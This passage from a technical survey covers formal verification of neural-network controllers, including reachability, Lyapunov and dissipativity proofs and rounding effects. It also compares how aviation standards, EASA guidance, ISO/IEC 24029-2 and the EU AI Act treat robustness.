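In the second study, a rover drives among obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position estimate can drift by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. A neural network that imitates a predictive controller steers the rover. Calculating the network's command ranges on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds. The results show how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so it can turn on the lights only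 when necessary. The rover needs the lights slightly earlier with the network than with the controller it imitates.

For the predictive controller, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state, and these missed many unsafe states. In a simpler test with one obstacle, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that tracks sets of states. The unsafe region NNV 2.0 computed was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second run and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because the excess built up over time.

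### Lyapunov functions

Reachability can show that a machine avoids certain states, but an engineer may also want it to settle at a target. A Lyapunov function *V* gives each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. If this number falls at every tick when the machine is not at the target, the state must approach the target. Tarraf and colleagues compute a function based on the same idea for finite-state machines, but here the states are continuous.

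With the controller *u* = −0.6*x*, the loop is *x*′ = −0.1*x*, so *V* = *x*² falls to 1% of its value at each tick. This proves that the loop is stable, even though the error bound based on *L* grows forever.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) defines two requirements for asymptotic stability. A run that starts close enough to the target must stay close to it, and it must approach the target over time. The target's region of attraction is the set of states from which the machine approaches it. Deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a controller with a single neuron.

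Most real machines can only be stable locally, because their motors have limited power. The proof then has to show that the state stays in the area where *V* is known to fall. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, illustrate why with the system *x*′ = 2*x*, which doubles every deviation. The function *V* = (*x*² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it falls at every tick that starts from a nonzero *x* between −0.5 and 0.5. For example, moving from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it from 3.10 to 2.81. But *V* has a peak at 0 instead of a minimum, so it falls as the state moves away from 0, and the state soon leaves the area.

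The usual remedy is to require *V* to have its minimum at the target, then choose a level *c* such that all states with *V* ≤ *c* lie inside the area. Since *V* falls, the state can never leave this smaller set, so the set is part of the region of attraction.

### Proving that the function falls

Training a network to have a suitable *V* at millions of sampled states does not prove that *V* decreases at the states between them. One way to prove it is to write the quantity that must not be negative as a sum of squares. For example, *x*² − 2*x* + 2 is always positive because it equals (*x* − 1)² + 1. A ReLU neuron with input *z* and output *y* suits this approach because the conditions *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z* and *y*(*y* − *z*) = 0 describe it exactly. A semidefinite program, which resembles a linear program but has matrices as unknowns, can then search for *V* and the squares together.

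Detailleur and colleagues tested this on a plant with two state variables, one of which grows by 5% per tick if the controller does nothing. The strongest command changes this variable by only 0.1, so no controller can bring it back once it exceeds 2. They trained a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each on 62,500 examples from a predictive controller. Seven rounds of optimisation produced a region of attraction that includes some states the predictive controller could not handle. They leave larger networks to future work, because large semidefinite programs take a lot of computation to solve.

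Other methods train the controller and *V* together, then search for violations. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) does this for a plant whose equations are partly unknown. The engineer lists functions that might appear in the equations, and measurements determine their coefficients. Training then alternates with a search for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, and these states become new training examples. Finally, an SMT solver checks the conditions everywhere except in a small ball around the target. Inside the ball, *V* and its rate of change are so close to 0 that their signs are hard for the solver to determine, so Hu and colleagues use a linear approximation of the plant instead.

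Verification is still the main difficulty. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) states that interval bounds are often too loose to be useful over large areas and that SMT solvers do not scale well. It therefore uses bounds on the network's slope and curvature to rule out violations in larger pieces of the state space. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the space into the regions where a ReLU network is linear and checks each one exactly. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the network so that *V* is always positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to check.

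Most of these proofs assume that the network gives a new command at every tick. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, study networks that receive a new reading only when a triggering rule is satisfied. This reduces communication, but the machine runs on an old command between readings. They derive conditions under which an inverted pendulum still settles, and choose the triggering rule to maximize the proven region of attraction.

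### Bounding the response to disturbances

An ordinary Lyapunov function shows that a machine recovers after a single push but does not limit the effect of pushes that continue. Dissipativity covers both. It uses a storage function *V*, which resembles stored energy, and a supply rate, which limits how much *V* can rise at each tick. For a disturbance *d* and a deviation *e*, a common supply rate is γ²*d*² − *e*². Adding up the limits over a whole run gives

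total of *e*² ≤ *V*(starting state) + γ² · total of *d*².

This inequality has the same form as the gain inequality for finite-state machines, with squares in place of absolute values. For the loop *x*′ = 0.2*x* + *d*, where the deviation is *x*, *V* = 1.25*x*² proves the inequality with γ = 1.25.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller and a storage function together. Their plant is an inverted pendulum half a metre long, whose motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The pendulum has two state variables, angle and speed, and the controller has two more. Training concentrates on the states and disturbances that come closest to violating the conditions. α,β-CROWN then checks that the state never leaves a certain region and that the dissipation inequality holds throughout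 that region.

The region's area is measured in the plane of angle and speed. In the first experiment, a disturbance could add or remove up to 10% of the motor's maximum torque. In the second, the torque could differ from the command by up to 25%, and the goal was only stability. The matrix method in the first row is older and replaces each nonlinear part with simpler bounds.

| Method | Area, disturbed torque | Total time | Area, uncertain motor | Total time |
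|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

In the first experiment, the final region is 78 times as large as the matrix method's. The more precise verifier made it 51 times as large without changing the controller or the storage function, so training contributed only another factor of 1.5.

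The proven gain, which Junnarkar and colleagues set at γ = 100, is loose. With a constant disturbance of 0.075 newton-metres, the largest allowed, it could permit a typical deviation of 7.5 (in radians and radians per second combined). The proof that the state stays in the certified region is therefore more useful than the gain bound.

### Recovery and finite precision

Finite-state systems can satisfy a stronger property, input-output dynamic stability, in which the output deviation allowed after each disturbance shrinks at a fixed rate. The table compares this property with the guarantees for neural controllers.

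| Guarantee | Time covered | Requires recovery? | Finite precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading allowance, finite-state system | Unlimited | Yes, at a fixed rate | Exact for the finite model |
| Error bound with a factor below 1 | Unlimited | Yes, down to a fixed remainder | Included through *D* |
| Forward reachability | Fixed number of ticks | No | Only if the tool allows for rounding |
| Forward-invariant set | Unlimited | No | Only with an added margin |
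| Backward search with rounded states | Whole encounter | No | Runs the actual networks |
| Backward search with uncertain estimates | Until a deadline | No | Usually ignored |
| Lyapunov function | Unlimited | Yes, within the region of attraction | Usually ignored |
| Dissipativity with a finite gain | Unlimited | Yes, but without a deadline | Usually ignored |

Reachability and invariance guarantee safety, but they don't guarantee recovery. After one disturbance, the machine could drift to the edge of the safe region and stay there forever. A Lyapunov function *V* guarantees recovery if the disturbance leaves the state inside the region of attraction. If *V* falls by at least a fixed percentage at each tick, the proof also limits how long recovery takes. A finite gain guarantees that the deviation dies out if the total disturbance is finite, but like other bounds on totals, it sets no time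 limit.

A stability proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail to hold on a real machine, which rounds its numbers. Consider the plant *x*′ = 1.1*x* + *u* with *u* = −0.6*x*. In exact arithmetic, *x* halves at each tick and approaches 0. Suppose the chip rounds each command to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If *x* starts at 0.01, the command rounds to 0 and *x* grows by 10% per tick. After 23 ticks, *x* is about 0.09 and the command becomes −0.1. This pushes *x* just below 0, where its magnitude starts to grow again, so *x* never settles at 0.

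One way to repair the proof is to treat rounding as a disturbance, as Teuber does in safety proofs. Rounding changes the command by at most 0.05, so *x* halves at each tick and then moves by at most 0.05. Its size therefore settles at or below 0.1, which may be good enough.

The numerical tools also have limits. The semidefinite solver used by Detailleur and colleagues has a tolerance of about one millionth. α,β-CROWN needs a strict inequality, so Junnarkar and colleagues leave out a small region around the target. Bak and Tran avoid rounding errors when analysing the networks by running the networks themselves, but they still use numerical optimisation to calculate the aircraft's movements. Alsmann and colleagues conclude from their complexity results that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible, but those results concern a single run of a network, and a closed loop runs it repeatedly.

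### How large the verified systems are

The machines in these studies have few state variables, even when the networks that control them are fairly large.

| System | State variables | Controller | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable plant | 2 | 10 hidden neurons, plus 2 that limit the command | Return to the target |
| Inverted pendulum | 2, plus 2 in the controller | 8 neurons | Bounded response to disturbances |
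| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | A short formula | 20 seconds on the runway |
| Rover with one obstacle | 3 | 256 hidden neurons | 2.5 seconds without a collision |
| Two aircraft, fast ownship | 8 | 45 networks of 300 neurons | No collision, with rounded inputs |

The last system is the largest, but its movements are easy to calculate because, within each second, the equations are linear and only relative positions and headings matter. The rounded state has just five numbers: two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed.

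For grid methods, the number of state variables matters more than the size of the network. The rover's grid had 100 values for each of three state variables and for time. With six state variables and the same spacing, the grid would have a million times as many points, and calculating the command ranges would take about 57 years instead of 30 minutes on the same hardware.

Methods that do not use a full grid can go somewhat further. The 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues included a stability problem for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables (its two position coordinates, its tilt and their rates of change). To make the problem suitable for more tools, its designers replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof for this model covers the real drone only if someone also bounds the difference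 between the two. *Hyperlyve* reports that splitting the problem into cases, as α,β-CROWN does, often takes too much computation for complex systems with more state variables.

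## What do certification rules ask about robustness?

Regulators and standards bodies mostly use "robustness" to mean that a system keeps working under abnormal or difficult conditions. They rarely limit how much an output may change when an input changes. The closest match to the mathematical property is a definition of model stability in European guidance on machine learning for aircraft, but the company seeking approval chooses the numbers.

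### Abnormal inputs in aviation software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, dates from December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists two kinds of test case that developers derive from the software's requirements: normal range and robustness. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, robustness tests for the more critical software must show "no untoward behaviour" when inputs or conditions are abnormal.

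The requirements determine what counts as unacceptable. Suppose a temperature sensor can report values from −60 to 150 °C, and a test sends 900. If the requirement is to ignore such a reading and raise a warning, software that does so passes. The test does not compare this output with the output for a different input. A latch that keeps an alarm on after one false signal also passes if the alarm is required to sound until somebody resets it. A developer can add a limit on output change to the requirements, but must then choose both the distance and the limit.

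Tests cover only the abnormal inputs that somebody thinks of. The flight computers in the Qantas accident handled a single spike well, so a test with one spike would not have revealed the problem.

DO-178C also allows stronger evidence. Its alternative methods include exhaustive input testing, which Jia and Rinard did by running a network on every combination of rounded inputs. A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets a proof replace some tests. An error in the verifier could then go unnoticed, so the developer has to determine whether the verifier needs qualification under a companion document, DO-330. Tobler and colleagues found such errors in a widely used certifier.

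### A definition of stability with missing quantifiers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Its glossary describes a stable model *f* as one that satisfies

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ implies ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε,

where δ and ε are positive numbers. This resembles uniform continuity, but the glossary does not specify whether the condition must hold for every ε or only for a chosen one. If some δ merely has to exist for each ε, the definition is uniform continuity, which excludes no deterministic network with finitely many input bits. If the applicant has to fix both numbers, the condition is a real limit on output change.

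Other parts of EASA's guidance suggest fixed numbers, though EASA doesn't prescribe the distance or ε. The applicant has to define acceptable levels of stability and robustness, and the disturbances should represent the model's operating conditions. For example, if sensor noise can reach 0.5 degrees, δ should be at least about 0.5.

A *K*-robust model meets the condition whenever *K* · δ ≤ ε, but a model that meets the condition need not be *K*-robust. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 2, an input change of 0.001 could change a stable model's output by 1.9, whereas a 4-robust model's output could change by at most 0.004.

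For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is too strict, because the network, like the thermostat, has to switch somewhere. The applicant can instead apply the condition to the network's scores or exclude a region around the boundary.

### Performance in foreseeable conditions

EASA defines robustness separately, as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For a machine-learning component, this includes generalisation (good performance on new data) and robustness in adverse conditions, such as rare combinations of circumstances, data unlike the training data and inputs an attacker has chosen.

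Generalisation is a statistical property. The applicant should bound the gap between the error rate during development and the error rate in operation. One formula in the guidance uses the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a family of models is:

gap < √((*d* · log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*p*)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *p* is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With *d* = 10,000, a million examples and *p* = 1%, the bound is 0.23. A model that is wrong on 1% of its training examples could therefore be wrong on up to 24% of new ones. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models. Even a tight bound would limit only how often the model is wrong, and a tiny change to a particular input could still alter its answer.

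Most of the expected evidence consists of tests. Stability tests must cover the whole operational design domain, the range of conditions the component is designed for. Performance tests only have to cover every pair of operating parameters. For example, four parameters with ten values each have 10,000 combinations, but 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values.

EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions, but limited to "local evaluations" in current research. This assessment fits image classifiers, whose certificates each apply to a single image. It is too pessimistic for small networks with few inputs, because enumeration or a Lipschitz bound can cover their whole input range.

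The guidance is most thorough about differences between the trained network and the version that runs. The applicant has to assess the effect of quantisation, set a tolerance for differences between the two versions' outputs, and show that conversion has preserved the required properties. EASA expects this last step to need specific methods such as formal verification. The applicant then repeats the stability and robustness checks on the converted network. The applicant also has to analyse differences between the training and onboard computers, such as different mathematical libraries, unless it verifies all the properties on the target hardware. Graphics processors will need new guidance, partly because their internal scheduling can vary.

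None of this is binding law yet. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 03, open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may not be present during the operation. A separate proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals.

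### Standards for machine learning

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but publication was still unconfirmed in December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a report with supporting information for mid-2027.

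EUROCAE calls ED-324 a process standard, so it governs how developers specify, build and check their products. Such standards usually leave numerical limits to the applicant, as DO-178C does, but only the final text of ED-324 can confirm whether it does the same.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. A developer can use it to plan and document a proof, but must first decide which property to prove. The proof covers the deployed network only if the developer verifies the deployed network itself or bounds how much it differs from the ideal one.

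In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report that the first part of the same series defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No real system could literally satisfy that definition. A planned third part should add tests and metrics, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt it will be detailed enough for the many ways people use AI.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

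Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness throughout their life cycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues point out that it contains no metric or threshold. It leaves the practical details to technical standards and does not specify whether the evidence should be a proof or a test. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, so the requirement applies to the actual product.

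A single numerical limit would make little sense, because the Act covers systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices. Tamponi and colleagues argue that any assessment must state which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand, which is similar to choosing an output distance and an input distance. They propose general standards for shared terms and separate standards for particular fields. Until such standards exist, a provider can't be sure what level of robustness is "appropriate".

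The requirement does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by the safety laws listed in section A of the Act's first annex.

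Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore meet that section's requirements through separate aviation rules, once EASA has adopted them.

| Document | Limit on output change? | Who chooses the distance and limit? | Proof or tests? | Must the deployed version have the property? | Status in December 2026 |
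|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Only if the software's requirements include one | The developer | Tests, with proof possible through DO-333 | Yes | In use |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | For stability, if δ and ε are fixed | The applicant | Mostly tests, with proof encouraged | Yes | Guidance, with a new issue proposed |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Publication unconfirmed |
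| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | If the user chooses to prove one | The user | Proof | Depends on which version the user verifies | Published in 2023 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No | The provider, until standards exist | Not specified | Yes, but with no set level | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Evidence for one small controller

Suppose a small ReLU network helps an aircraft hold its speed. At each tick, it reads the deviation *x* from the target speed, between −10 and 10 metres per second, and outputs a correction. It has no memory. The sensor sends 16-bit readings that can be wrong by up to 0.1, and the developer decides that such an error must not change the correction by 0.04 or more.

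The ideal network has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, and rounding changes its output by at most 0.001. An input change of 0.1 can therefore alter the deployed network's output by at most 0.3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.032, which is within the limit. The developer can also run the deployed network on all 65,536 readings and compare the outputs for readings up to 0.1 apart. At a million runs per second, the runs take less than a tenth of a second.

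| Evidence | Document it supports | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with missing, frozen and out-of-range readings | DO-178C | Behaviour on abnormal inputs that nobody tested |
| Lipschitz proof with an allowance for rounding | ISO/IEC 24029-2 and EASA's stability objectives | The effect of sensor errors above 0.1 on the aircraft |
| Run of the deployed network on every reading | EASA's stability objectives, and DO-178C as an alternative method | Behaviour over a sequence of readings |
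| Tests with ice on the sensor, unusual loads and hostile inputs | EASA's robustness objectives | Performance in conditions outside the tests |
| Records of all these checks | Article 15, through future aviation rules | Whether the level of robustness is "appropriate" |

ARP6983/ED-324 would add whatever process records its final text requires.

This evidence is strong for single corrections but does not prove that the aircraft holds its speed. A Lipschitz constant does not depend on the direction of the response, so a network that speeds the aircraft up when it is already too fast could pass the same stability check. EASA also expects tests of the component with its sensors and surrounding systems, which would probably expose such an obvious error. A guarantee for every flight would need a closed-loop proof, and the developer would have to include that goal in the system's requirements.

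The network also receives its readings from other software. If a filter averages the last five readings, one wrong reading can affect five corrections. If the filter instead keeps a rejected value until a later event, the error can last much longer. A stability proof for the network covers neither case, because it doesn't include the filter. The test for bounded disturbance memory could provide a limit on how long the error lasts if the developer applied it to the filter and network together.
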